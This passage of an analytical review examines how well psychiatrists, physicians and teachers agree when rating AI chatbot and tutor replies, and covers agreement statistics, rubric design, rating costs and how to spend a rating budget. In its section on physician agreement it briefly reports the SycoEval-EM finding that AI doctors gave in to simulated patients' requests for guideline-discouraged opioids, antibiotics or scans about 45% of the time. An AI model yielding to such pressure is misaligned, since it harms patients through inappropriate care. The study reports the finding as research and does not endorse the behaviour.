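| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
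| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

The psychiatrists agreed no better on correctness than on empathy, even though correctness meant conformity with clinical evidence and should have been the easiest factor to judge from guidelines. One possible reason is that most of the replies were about equally correct, and a narrow range of quality lowers the ICC.

The three psychiatrists disagreed most about psychosis, suicide and self-harm. On average, ratings deviated from their mean by 0.602 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but it could be very small, since its confidence interval runs from 0.024 to 0.256 points. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists differ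 in how much risk they tolerate and in how directive they think a chatbot should be. A ceiling effect may also contribute, because if all three consider an ADHD reply harmless, they will all choose the same end of the harm scales.

Some psychiatrists tended to score higher than others. Psychiatrist A averaged 4.19 across all factors, B 3.76 and C 3.64. A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The widest gap was on boundaries, where A averaged 3.82 and C 2.13. A gave 170 replies a 4 for boundaries, and C gave 163 of those replies a 2.

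Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards and identified three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first and generally passed replies that avoided direct harm, even if they offered little therapeutic help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and failed a safe but cold reply if it made the user close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and circumstances, and was the one who wanted an explicit reminder that the reply came from an AI.

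These accounts explain the boundaries scores, but the harm scores are more confusing. C gave the highest ratings of the three for severity of harm (4.73) and likelihood of harm (4.78), which Jafari and colleagues interpret as C seeing the most danger in the replies. Yet they also describe every scale as running from 1 for the worst to 5 for the best. If so, C thought the replies almost harmless, which is more plausible for ordinary answers from mainstream chatbots. C would then have been the strictest psychiatrist on disclosure but the most lenient on harm, not uniformly demanding as the paper describes.

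The interviews are also limited as evidence because the psychiatrists explained their standards after finishing the ratings, and the researchers were looking for explanations of patterns they had already found. People can give a coherent reason for a habit they never chose deliberately. But C's account matches a very regular pattern of scores, which would be hard to produce by inventing reasons afterwards.

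Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) also describes a poll of more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference where the researchers presented their results. The audience split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The article gives neither the questions nor the counts, so the poll shows little more than that these three psychiatrists were not unusual in disagreeing.

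### Why the rater matters in one study and hardly at all in the other

Agreement among physicians was roughly similar and low in both studies, with a kappa of about 0.36 in HealthBench and a pooled ICC of 0.269 among the psychiatrists. The findings on the cause of the disagreement appear to conflict. Which physician was rating accounts for only 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench, but the psychiatrists' scores depended heavily on who was rating.

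Part of the conflict disappears when the differences are put in similar units. A and C differed by 0.55 points overall, or about 14% of the scale's range. HealthBench's standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points implies that the strictest and most lenient of three randomly chosen physicians would differ by about 11 points on average. The comparison is rough because HealthBench's figure is based on shares of yes-or-no marks and the psychiatrists' on mean scores, but the psychiatrists don't appear to differ unusually in overall leniency. A and C differed most on boundaries (42% of the range) and empathy (31%), and by 10% to 18% on the other six factors.

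HealthBench's 2.4% cannot capture differences of this kind, because a physician who is strict about disclosure and lenient about harm would look average. Borgohain and Mariathas added a physician-by-criterion term, which is a better guide, and it halved the criterion's share of the variance. Taken at face value, this means that about 8% of the variance came from physicians applying the criteria differently, more than three times the 2.4% from general leniency. The expected gap between the strictest and most lenient of three physicians on a single criterion would then be about 23 points, which is within the range of the psychiatrists' gaps.

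That estimate is uncertain because statistical software can also produce an even split, with no change elsewhere, when it can't tell two terms apart. Borgohain and Mariathas say that a fully crossed model, which would separate physicians from criteria properly, was too demanding to compute on so many marks. The true share could be close to zero or most of the 15.8% that they attributed to the criterion.

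The format of the questions also affects how much physicians disagree. HealthBench's 34 criteria are "consensus criteria", and The Decoder describes the related Consensus dataset as containing only highly validated ones. What a good reply should contain had therefore largely been settled before the marking began, and physicians only had to judge whether a reply met the criterion. The psychiatrists' scale had a written description of each point, but A and C could still hold opposite views on whether a reply needs to say that it comes from an AI.

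Yes-or-no marks also hide some differences between physicians and exaggerate others. Two physicians who would score a reply 3 and 5 out of 5 might both mark it "met", which conceals consistent differences in strictness. Two who both consider it borderline could choose opposite marks, so a tiny difference of opinion, or a passing mood, becomes complete disagreement and ends up in the residual.

Three people are too few to show how much psychiatrists differ in general. If someone with A's views had taken C's place, most of the gap on boundaries would have vanished. Jafari and colleagues also chose psychiatrists who differed in subspecialty, theoretical orientation and the patients they treat, which makes differences easier to find. But HealthBench's physicians came from many countries and specialties and still differed little in overall leniency. The narrower questions probably explain more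 of the contrast than the choice of raters does.

### Questions on which physicians agree

Physicians can agree very well on whether something plainly happened in a text. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated emergency consultations in which a patient, played by a language model, pressed an AI doctor for a treatment that guidelines advise against. The patient wanted opioids for recent back pain, antibiotics for viral sinusitis or a brain scan for a migraine, and repeated the request over ten exchanges. Two physicians then read 95 of the conversations and recorded whether the AI doctor gave in.

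The physicians' kappa was 0.936, and the published rates imply that they disagreed on only about three conversations. The request was already known to be wrong under the guidelines, so the physicians only had to check whether the AI doctor agreed to it. The AI doctor also gave in about 45% of the time, and such an even split keeps chance agreement low, so a few disagreements lower kappa only slightly.

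The physicians agreed slightly less when they judged how the AI doctor refused. Kappa was 0.895 for whether a refusal was appropriate, with about five disagreements. One physician called ten conversations evasive and the other called five, which implies that the disagreements all went in the same direction. Whether a doctor has dodged a question depends partly on manner, and the physicians seem to have had different thresholds for evasiveness.

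Two oncologists also agreed well in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They judged whether a computer program had appropriately marked models' cancer treatment decisions as correct, partial or incorrect. They gave the same answer on 22 of the 25 items they both reviewed (weighted kappa 0.757). On the other three, one oncologist accepted a mark of "partial" and the other upgraded it to "correct".

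This is weaker evidence of agreement about medicine. The oncologists saw both the guideline answer and the program's verdict, either of which could have anchored their judgments, and they were told not to question the guideline answer. With only 25 items, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 70% to 96%. Zhang and colleagues separately asked two other oncologists to review 80 of the guideline answers without seeing any model's output. Both reviewers called the answer wrong in only two cases, which supports the idea that oncologists largely accept a written guideline as a standard.

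*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison with the psychiatrists. It covers suicide, one of the topics that most divided the psychiatrists, but its clinicians reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. Six psychologists, counsellors and family therapists rated 90 simulated conversations, with three raters for each conversation. They judged five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it asked about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help. They rated each aspect "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant", using a form with 30 defined items to reach their ratings. All the clinicians and researchers worked for Spring Health, a mental health company, and shared habits there may have raised the clinicians' agreement.

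| Task | Raters per item | Two raters gave the same answer | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the AI doctor give in? (Peng and colleagues) | 2 physicians | about 97% | kappa 0.936 |
| Was the program's verdict right? (Zhang and colleagues) | 2 oncologists | 88% | weighted kappa 0.757 |
| Was the chatbot safe about suicide? (Bentley and colleagues) | 3 clinicians | 83% | alpha 0.77 |
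| Did the reply meet the criterion? (HealthBench) | usually 2 physicians | 78% | kappa about 0.36 |

The last two rows show that the coefficients can be misleading on their own. Two of Spring Health's clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time, only five percentage points more than two of HealthBench's physicians, but their chance-corrected agreement was twice as high. The clinicians spread their ratings fairly evenly over four categories, so two of them choosing at random would have agreed about 28% of the time. HealthBench's yes-or-no marks were lopsided, so chance agreement was about 65%.

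Pooling probably raised the alpha as well. Clinicians often chose "high potential for harm" when rating whether the chatbot had checked for suicidal thoughts, but rarely when rating whether it had noticed any sign of risk. Clinicians who recognised only which aspects usually went badly would still show some agreement in the pooled figure.

The clinicians also sometimes disagreed sharply. All three gave the same rating in 75% of judgments, but among the 229 pairs who disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" against "high potential for harm", with 63 pairs. The form may have caused some of these splits, because a single serious failing put the whole aspect in the worst category. If one clinician thought the chatbot had encouraged the user to contact a trusted person and another thought it hadn't, their ratings could be at opposite ends of the scale.

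### Can better questions remove the disagreement?

These results support two explanations for why physicians disagree. The first is that the task is poorly specified. Physicians lack information about the patient, or the instructions are too vague, and better prompts and criteria would bring them into agreement. The second is that physicians hold different and defensible ideas of good care, so they would disagree however well the researchers designed the task.

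The best quantitative support for the first view comes from HealthBench, where physicians disagreed twice as often when the prompt lacked information. The suicide ratings suggest that detailed definitions also help, but the two mental health studies differ in too many ways to show that the form made the difference. Most of the disagreement in HealthBench remains unexplained. Physicians disagreed in 13% of cases even when the prompt had no labelled uncertainty, so supplying the missing facts would still leave plenty of disagreement.

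Jafari and colleagues favour the second view and doubt that adjudication (settling disagreements by discussion) would help. Their psychiatrists had already calibrated their ratings together. More discussion might make them conform without changing their professional judgment, and there may be no correct answer to discover. One psychiatrist said that the profession is only 54% accurate at predicting suicide, which makes it hard to prove a colleague wrong about how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user.

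Clinicians can agree without repeated discussion pressuring them to conform. At Spring Health, researchers gave clinicians general feedback after each batch of 30 conversations, but this doesn't seem to have pushed them towards a common view, since alpha was 0.81 after the first batch and 0.77 at the end. Conformity is still a reasonable worry because the initial training could have produced some.

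The training and the form settled some questions of value before the rating began. Bentley and colleagues class a chatbot's failure to say that it is an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Psychiatrist C would probably consider that too lenient, and A might not count it as a fault at all. Clinicians using the form don't have to decide this themselves, because its designers chose the classification after consulting guidelines, outside experts and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. The two views are compatible, because a precise rule can make clinicians' ratings agree even if the clinicians still disagree about the rule.

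We can't tell from these studies how much of the disagreement each view explains, partly because some of it may have other causes. The pathologists who reversed their own diagnoses of atypia were looking at the same tissue, presumably with the same standards. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that this kind of inconsistency might account for 20% to 40% of HealthBench's residual, but they are extrapolating from biopsies. Neither they nor Jafari and colleagues had data from physicians rating the same reply twice. Repeat ratings would be cheap to add to a study of this size and would show which splits come from unsteady judgment. Unsteadiness can't be the main cause of disagreement about boundaries, because C's scores there were so regular, but it might be for correctness or relevance, where the gaps between psychiatrists' averages were much smaller.

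## How much teachers disagree, and about what

Observers of human teachers can disagree even about what happened in a classroom. Thomas and colleagues' paper on labelled data in education describes a study in which observers labelled the activities in classroom videos. Raw agreement often exceeded 90%, but kappa was low. The researchers attributed the low kappa to observers marking the start or end of the same activity at slightly different moments.

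In one example, two coders marked the lines that showed a student error in an eleven-line extract from an online maths lesson. When the student answered 17u instead of −17u, one coder marked the answer itself and the other marked the tutor's "Not quite". Both marked the on-screen notice between those two lines. Although both had clearly noticed the wrong answer, they agreed on seven of the eleven lines, which gives a kappa of only about 0.21. Raters of a chatbot's reply don't have this problem, because they all judge the same block of text.

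A single lesson may also give an observer little to judge. A tutor whose student makes no mistakes, for example, can't show how she handles them. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (Thomas, Abijuru Kamikazi and colleagues, 2026) examined six skills, such as reacting to an error or giving effective praise, in 86 undergraduates who taught maths remotely to middle school students. A language model searched the session transcripts and found an occasion to use a given skill in 61.1% of cases before the tutors took a training course and 68.9% afterwards.

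Two researchers read ten of these transcripts to check the model. Their kappa on whether an occasion had arisen was at least 0.73 for every skill. Their kappa on whether the tutor had handled it well was at least 0.80 for five skills and zero for the sixth, reacting to errors, even though they nearly always agreed. When almost all the marks fall in one category, as they did here, a single disagreement among ten transcripts can reduce kappa to zero.

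Teachers can also disagree when marking students' work, a more familiar task. In *Human or AI?* (2025), an instructor and a teaching assistant gave students' design projects the same score only 30% to 40% of the time, with kappas from 0 to 0.12. The samples were probably small, and grading a project is a different skill from judging a tutor's reply.

### Ratings of AI tutors

Published agreement figures for AI tutors range from excellent to none. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported one of the higher figures in *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus*. They had two graduate students in education rate 600 replies by an AI teaching assistant to forum questions from 85 university courses, ranging from criminal law to transportation systems. The raters scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 on up to five levels of teaching skill, from clearing up a confusion to helping students build on each other's ideas.

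The two raters gave the same score in 87% of cases, differed by one point in 11.2%, and differed by two points in 1.8%. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.78, which could be the reliability of a single rater's scores or of the two raters' average. If it is the reliability of the average, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a single-rater reliability of about 0.64.

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked experienced tutors to rate replies to primary school students' maths mistakes. Six tutors rated each of two sets of 20 conversations, scoring how useful, caring and human-sounding the replies were from 0 to 10. Four of the six were PhD students who rated both sets, and the other two were undergraduates. For overall quality, the reliability of the six tutors' average rating, ICC(2,6), was 0.81 in one set and 0.77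 in the other, which Cho and colleagues describe as good.

The "6" means that these figures describe the mean of six tutors. Solving the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of one rater gives

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\rho_k}{k - (k-1)\rho_k} = \frac{0.81}{6 - 5 \times 0.81} \approx 0.42$$

One tutor's ratings would therefore have a reliability of about 0.42 in the first set and 0.36 in the second. For ratings of how human the reply sounded, the published reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.58 imply only 0.23 and 0.19 for one tutor. A developer who expected the published reliability of 0.81 but hired one tutor to label each reply would get data about half as reliable as expected.

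These figures don't show that tutors agree more than psychiatrists do, although even 0.42 is higher than the 0.269 for a single psychiatrist. Cho and colleagues deliberately mixed replies by novices, expert teachers and a language model with several kinds of guidance, and a wider range of quality raises the ICC. The estimates are also imprecise because each set has only 20 conversations.

Many tutoring studies borrow their criteria from MRBench, which *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024) introduced. MRBench is a set of labelled replies by seven language models to students' maths mistakes. Its eight dimensions include whether the tutor recognises the mistake, shows where it is, avoids revealing the answer and makes clear what the student should do next. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) applied the same dimensions to an AI tutor's feedback on programming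 exercises at the University of California, Berkeley. Two people labelled 20 interactions, and their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.76 across the dimensions. That is respectable, but the sample was very small, and agreement on an individual dimension could be weak despite the average.

The LearnLM Team at Google (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*. The team had 189 educators play students in 1,333 match-ups. In each match-up, an educator talked with one AI tutor and then another, in one of 49 scenarios. About three people from a pool of 206 educators and teaching experts then reviewed each match-up without knowing which model was which. Leaving out ties, the reviewers judged Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro the better tutor 71.3% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61.0% of the time against ChatGPT-4o.

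These percentages measure how often each model won votes, not how often reviewers agreed. Gemini could win 71.3% of votes if all the reviewers agreed on every match-up and chose Gemini in 71.3% of them, or if they split in roughly that proportion on each one. In the second case, two reviewers who both had a preference would agree only about 59% of the time (0.713² + 0.287²), not much better than chance. A large panel can rank models confidently in either case, so a clear winner is weak evidence of how reliable a single expert's vote would be as training data.

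Agreement was lowest in a pilot study for L2-Bench, a planned test of how well AI systems design language lessons. In *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education*, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) asked 39 postgraduates whether each task's marking criteria could tell a strong answer from a weak one. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.01 overall and no higher than 0.10 in any of 12 areas of teaching. The result is weak evidence about teachers, because only eight of the postgraduates had taught before. They were also judging marking criteria instead of replies.

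Edgell and colleagues also report Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether a set of items gives consistent results. It was 0.95, which they take as early evidence that the tasks measure one underlying concept. But alpha could also be this high if some people were generous with every rubric and others were harsh with every rubric, even if the raters didn't agree with each other. Both statistics fit ratings that depended mainly on who gave them.

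| Study | Raters per item | What they judged | Published figure | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2 education graduate students | Forum replies, five levels of skill | ICC 0.78 | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| Niousha and colleagues | 2 people | Programming feedback, MRBench dimensions | mean kappa 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Cho and colleagues, overall quality | 6 tutors | Replies to maths mistakes | ICC(2,6) 0.81 and 0.77 | 0.42 and 0.36 |
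| Cho and colleagues, human-sounding | 6 tutors | The same replies | ICC(2,6) 0.64 and 0.58 | 0.23 and 0.19 |
| Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz | 4 to 11 educators | AI lesson plans | alpha about 0, later 0.27 | the same |
| Edgell and colleagues | varied, often 3 or more postgraduates | Whether a rubric was adequate | alpha −0.01 | the same |

The two highest single-rater figures come from pairs of raters who labelled specific features of a reply, while the lower ones come from larger groups who gave broad ratings of quality. The difference could come from the question, the training or the number of raters. Whatever the cause, it is a reason not to quote any one of these figures as the general level of agreement between teachers.

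### What divides them

In *Teaching Spell Checkers to Teach*, Siddiqui, Cavez and colleagues (2026) built a spell checker that turns a misspelling into a short lesson. A child who writes "heelthy" might have to mark the base of the word, then read that its spelling goes back to Old English, and then see a table of the sounds that "ea" can stand for. Ten specialists in spelling instruction rated transcripts of such lessons with simulated students, with five specialists rating each transcript. They gave each step the spell checker took two scores from 1 to 5, one for whether the reason behind it was valid and one for whether the action was appropriate.

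The experts agreed perfectly about the reasoning in 74.7% of cases and about the action in only 26.7%. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that expert teachers share principles but often differ over how to apply them. That sounds right, but the first figure is weak evidence for it because the reasoning scores averaged 4.90 out of 5. If each expert gave a 5 to about 94% of the steps, chosen at random, all five would still match on roughly three-quarters of them, so generous scoring alone could explain the agreement.

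The action scores averaged 4.32 and varied much more than the reasoning scores. Given that spread, fewer than three-quarters of them can have been 5s, and experts who scored without regard to the action in front of them would agree perfectly at most 21% of the time. The observed 26.7% is slightly higher, so the experts may have agreed more about the actions than about the reasoning, although the headline figures suggest the opposite. There is a small risk that the figures for the two questions are swapped, because the paper numbers the questions differently in its method and its results.

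The experts' written notes are more informative than either percentage. The experts disagreed about sequence, such as whether to discuss the parts of a word before matching its letters to sounds. They also disagreed about how deep an explanation should go for children of different ages, and about terminology, such as "vowel team" versus "vowel digraph". A developer could remove the disagreements about terminology with a glossary, but the others are real differences about how to teach.

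The best-known disagreement is over whether to tell students how to solve a problem or ask them questions. In one conversation that Cho and colleagues used, a student says that 6 times 9 + 2 is 99. Without guidance on teaching, GPT-4o worked through both steps and gave the answer, 56. When given a list of teaching steps to follow, it asked the student what 6 times 9 is. The first reply is clear and correct but leaves the student nothing to do. Petukhova and Kochmar's annotators split over a milder version of this choice in the problem about Jason's drive, where neither reply gave the answer.

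Teachers also disagree about how much support to give. Thomas and colleagues point out that one experienced educator may label a hint "effective scaffolding", meaning temporary support that helps a student do what she can't yet do alone, while another labels it "giving away the answer", and they regard both labels as defensible. A hint that one student needs can spoil the exercise for another, and the transcript seldom shows which kind of student received it.

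Teachers also differ over when to correct a mistake, and published rubrics contradict each other on this. Suppose a student adds 118 and 18 and gets 126, and the tutor replies, "You forgot to carry the 1." This is good tutoring on at least three MRBench dimensions, because the tutor recognises the mistake, shows where it is and doesn't reveal the answer. The same reply scores zero on Thomas and colleagues' rubric for human tutors, which counts pointing out the error directly as a failure and awards the point only if the tutor asks the student to explain her thinking or prompts her to try again.

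The undergraduates in that study had trouble with this rule. Before training, reacting to errors was their weakest of six skills. They scored 0.70 out of 1 on it, and 0.92 or more on three of the others. Some of the gap is surely due to lack of skill, but part of it may be that many people consider directly correcting a mistake a good way to help.

A rater's assumptions about the unseen student also matter. The best evidence comes from *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, in which teachers judged whether automatic feedback on English learners' essays would be comprehensible to a learner at a stated level. Alpha was −0.18 for elementary learners, then rose to 0.17 and 0.39 at the two intermediate levels, and the teachers were unanimous at the advanced level. Teachers apparently find it easy to picture an advanced learner coping with an explanation, but have quite different ideas of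 what a near-beginner can read. The trend is only suggestive, because changes in how often the teachers answered "Yes" could also move alpha.

Teachers can judge the same conversation differently depending on whether they took part in it or read it afterwards. When the educators in Google's study played students, they ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equal first for helping them reach their learning goals. Experts from the same profession who later read those conversations put Gemini clearly ahead. One educator wrote that they would have loved ChatGPT-4o as a lazy student but, as a tutor, judged it "not good at all". The LearnLM Team attributes the shift to a tension between what students find immediately helpful and what is sound teaching, which seems plausible. A developer can therefore change the result by choosing whether experts play the student or read the conversation afterwards.

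Any list of causes like this is provisional, because teachers don't always agree on what a criticism is about. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz collected written comments on the weakest aspect of each AI lesson plan, and two educators sorted 99 of them by topic. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was above 0.6 for only two topics, the tutor's role and monotony, and was 0.47 or lower for the rest.

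### Real agreement or an easier question?

Researchers usually respond to disagreement by training the raters and tightening the criteria. In *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning* (2026), two coders separately coded 20 pieces of AI feedback on students' science work. They then discussed every difference and revised their interpretations of the criteria until they agreed on all 20. When they separately coded a random fifth of the full dataset, they agreed on 89% to 100% of the marks. Kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, excluding several criteria where the marks varied too little to calculate it.

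The coders reached this agreement on new items without consulting each other, so they had learned to apply the criteria in the same way. But one of the questions was whether the feedback prompted students to reflect on or justify their thinking. Two people can agree that a reply contains such a prompt while disagreeing about whether the student needed one at that moment.

Training doesn't seem to be enough without a narrow question. The postgraduates in the L2-Bench pilot had five hours of in-person training, including practice tasks and discussions meant to align their standards, and still agreed no better than chance. Li and colleagues' two raters, who were studying education, had a training session with 20 sample replies and reached an ICC of 0.81 when the researchers checked after 80 replies. They had a description of observable behaviour for each score, while the postgraduates had to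 decide whether a whole rubric was good enough. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that the narrower question made the difference, but they give no reason to think that more hours of discussion would have brought the postgraduates into agreement.

The reply about carrying the 1 shows the effect of narrow criteria more directly. Researchers who coded the tutors' written answers about reacting to errors had kappas of 0.89 and 1.00, and the two people who used the MRBench dimensions averaged 0.76. Both pairs agreed well, yet their rubrics would mark the same reply in opposite ways. The people who wrote each rubric, rather than the raters, had decided whether a tutor should point out a mistake, much as the designers of the suicide-risk form decided in advance how serious it is for a chatbot not to say that it is an AI.

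There is still a good case for using narrow criteria. If a developer has decided that a tutor should ask questions before explaining, narrow criteria help raters recognise whether it does. Anyone who disagrees with that decision can also see it in the rubric, whereas a single score for "quality" hides what each rater valued. But it would be a mistake to present the resulting kappa as evidence that teachers endorse the decision.

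Thomas and colleagues note that broad judgments, such as a rating from 1 to 5 for the quality of a tutor's support, are often more closely related to what students go on to learn than counts of simple behaviours are. They are also much harder to agree on. If that holds for AI tutors, a developer who narrows the criteria to those with high kappas may also discard the judgments that matter most. Averaging several teachers' broad ratings would be the better choice where the budget allows, since the six tutors in Cho and colleagues' study reached 0.82 for usefulness in both sets without reducing it to a checklist.

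Published labels can also hide disagreement among raters. When Li and colleagues' raters differed by two points, an author discussed the case with both of them and took the majority view. When they differed by one point, the author and the two raters divided the cases among themselves for a second review. Roughly one score in eight was therefore decided after further review, which the final score doesn't show. Li and colleagues documented their procedure, but Thomas and colleagues cite a review of research on AI in higher education in which 51.5% of the articles reported no reliability figures or coding protocol.

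### The same teacher on another day

There is very little evidence on whether a teacher who rates the same reply twice would give it the same score. In the lesson plan study, a group of educators rated eight unchanged plans in two rounds several weeks apart, without knowing which plans had changed. The mean rating was 4.39 in the first round and 4.51 in the second. This shows that the group's standard held steady, which was what the researchers needed to know. But the means don't measure each educator's consistency, because they could be just as close if half the educators had raised their scores and the other half had lowered them.

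Li and colleagues' ICC was also fairly stable, falling only from 0.81 at the early check to 0.78 at the end. But two raters can drift in the same direction and still agree. As with physicians, only repeat ratings by the same person would show how much of the disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves. Repeat ratings would help most with the broad judgments, for which a single tutor's reliability is around 0.4.

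### Judging labels by what students learn

Thomas and colleagues argue that researchers should test labels for teaching against students' learning instead of relying on consensus among raters. They suggest two kinds of test. One is to check whether a label predicts an outside measure, such as whether students who receive "good support" make fewer errors on related problems. The other is to build a system on the labels and compare its students with a control group. A trial of Tutor CoPilot, a program that advises human tutors during lessons, made this kind of comparison between students whose tutors received its advice and students whose tutors didn't.

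Trials are appealing because they make a disagreement between teachers partly a question of fact. Two teachers may never persuade each other about whether to tell students the answer or ask them questions, but they could both accept a trial that gave one group of students hints and another group answers.

Such trials are too coarse to check individual labels, though. Edgell and colleagues describe one in which Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi studied 165 students. Those tutored with the team's AI system did 5.5% better at solving problems independently than those with human tutoring alone. The probability that the improvement was genuine was 93.6%, so even this trial left some doubt about whether the system helped. A result like this can support a whole system, but it doesn't show which of two replies to Jason's problem was better, and preference data consist of thousands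 of such choices.

A wrong label can also predict learning. Thomas and colleagues give the example of raters who mistake frustration for confusion. Students in either state tend to do badly, so the wrong label would still predict low scores, but a tutor trained on it would respond to the wrong problem.

Observing what students do immediately after reading feedback is easier to run as a test, and it can distinguish tutors that raters score similarly. Niousha and colleagues compared two versions of their programming tutor, used in different years. Both ran on GPT-4, but the second also used a list of common misconceptions written by instructors. Both versions scored close to perfect on the MRBench dimensions. The first recognised the student's mistake in 94.2% of messages and the second in 98.2%.

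The two versions differed more clearly in the students' next attempts. Depending on the assignment, 64% to 74% of the sentences in the first version's feedback influenced the student's next change to the code, compared with 81% to 86% for the second version. With the second version, students also applied the advice correctly much more often on the first two assignments, but slightly less often on the fourth.

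These figures also have weaknesses. Different students used the two versions, and a language model labelled which sentences had influenced the code, although its labels agreed well with people's on a sample of 20 interactions. The main weakness is that students can act on feedback without learning from it. A tutor who dictated the corrected line of code would score very well, because nearly every student would copy it and it would work.

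A delayed test of what students can do alone would identify that tutor, but someone still has to choose the test. *The Assistance Dilemma* found with simulated students that the choice of learning measure can determine whether teaching or simply telling scores better. Teachers who disagree about when to give the answer may well disagree about which test to use.

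## What expert ratings cost and how to spend a small budget

Averaging several experts' ratings, asking the same expert twice and writing detailed rubrics can all make expert judgments more dependable, but each takes expert hours. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to use those hours.

### Pay and time

Mercor, an American company that supplies experts to the large AI developers, advertises $110 to $250 an hour for physicians and $60 to $150 for lawyers, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news report. The average for AI trainers of all kinds is $31 an hour. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* also gives $250 an hour as Mercor's top rate for dermatologists. Mercor's chief executive says developers want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply, though he has an interest in advertising the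 demand.

Rates differ greatly between platforms. In December 2026, the job board in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed work in law, medicine and finance at $24 an hour on one platform and $300 on another. That category is too broad to show what physicians earn.

Teachers' pay is harder to estimate. Dagens PS lists rates for physicians, lawyers and finance specialists but none for teachers, and Mercor's overall average of $111 covers too many professions to indicate what teachers earn.

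Developers probably pay more for expert ratings than the experts receive. Mercor pays its experts over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, while its annualised gross revenue passed $2 billion in June. If both figures cover the same period, developers pay about $1.37 for each dollar an expert receives.

Experts' hours also include work other than rating. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes an emergency physician who bases her test questions on decades of practice and rewrites answers that could mislead or alarm a patient. Mercor's experts grade answers with rubrics that they create after consulting colleagues, so the cost of each rating includes some of that preparation.

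Few published studies report how long expert ratings take. The best figure comes from Shah and colleagues' study of rubrics for clinical notes, where clinicians spent 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric. A simple comparison should take less time. If each takes five minutes, 3,000 comparisons would take 250 hours and cost $27,500 to $62,500 at Mercor's advertised rates for physicians.

OpenAI's spending can't be worked out this way. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample responses, but that total doesn't show how many physicians judged each response, how long they took or what OpenAI paid them. OpenAI also says that a physician reviews a new response "every few minutes", but that is the pace of the whole programme, not the length of one review.

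### How few experts stand behind a dataset

A very small panel can produce a large number of ratings. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 scores that just 11 physicians had given across seven published studies of medical AI, an average of about 840 each. The 160 clinicians mentioned in the abstract wrote some of the answers. Buckley and colleagues warn that with panels this small, often from one institution or specialty, it is unclear whether other graders would reach the same findings.

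| Dataset | Experts | Items | Experts per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench's check on its marking | 186 physicians | 29,511 pairs of reply and criterion | 2 in 94% of cases |
| Jafari and colleagues, mental health | 3 psychiatrists | 360 replies | 3 |
| LearnLM Team, tutoring | 206 educators | 1,333 match-ups | about 3 |
| Li and colleagues, course forums | 2 graduate students | 600 replies | 2 |
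| Shah and colleagues, clinical notes | 20 clinicians | 823 cases | 2 |

Developers also choose how many criteria to pay for per item. HealthBench has a median of 11 per conversation, while *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, has 30 for each of its 2,500 cases.

### More items or more raters

Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 ratings and wants to know how often physicians would prefer a new model's answers to an old model's. Assume every pair of answers has a correct choice and each rating matches it 75% of the time, so the error rate $e$ is 0.25. The developer could collect one rating on each of 3,000 pairs, or collect three on each of 1,000 pairs and use the majority choice.

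Let $X$ be +1 if the new model's answer is truly better and −1 if the old model's is, and let $Y$ be the recorded rating in the same code. A rating equals $X$ with probability $1-e$ and $-X$ with probability $e$, so on average

$$E[Y \mid X] = (1-e)X - eX = (1-2e)X$$

Errors therefore shrink the average rating towards zero, here by half. To recover the true average, the developer divides the average rating by $1-2e$, but this also magnifies its random error. If each model wins about half the pairs, $X$ and $Y$ both have a variance of 1, and the corrected average of $n$ ratings has a variance of

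$$\frac{1}{n(1-2e)^2}$$

The average of $n$ perfect labels would have a variance of $1/n$, so $n$ noisy ratings are as informative as $n(1-2e)^2$ perfect labels. With one rating per pair, 3,000 ratings are as informative as 3,000 × 0.25, or 750, perfect labels.

A majority vote of three raters is correct when all three or exactly two are right, which has a probability of 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, or about 0.844. The error rate falls to 0.156 and the factor rises to 0.473, but the budget covers only 1,000 pairs, which are worth about 473 perfect labels. A majority vote of five is correct 90% of the time, but the budget covers only 600 pairs, which are worth about 377.

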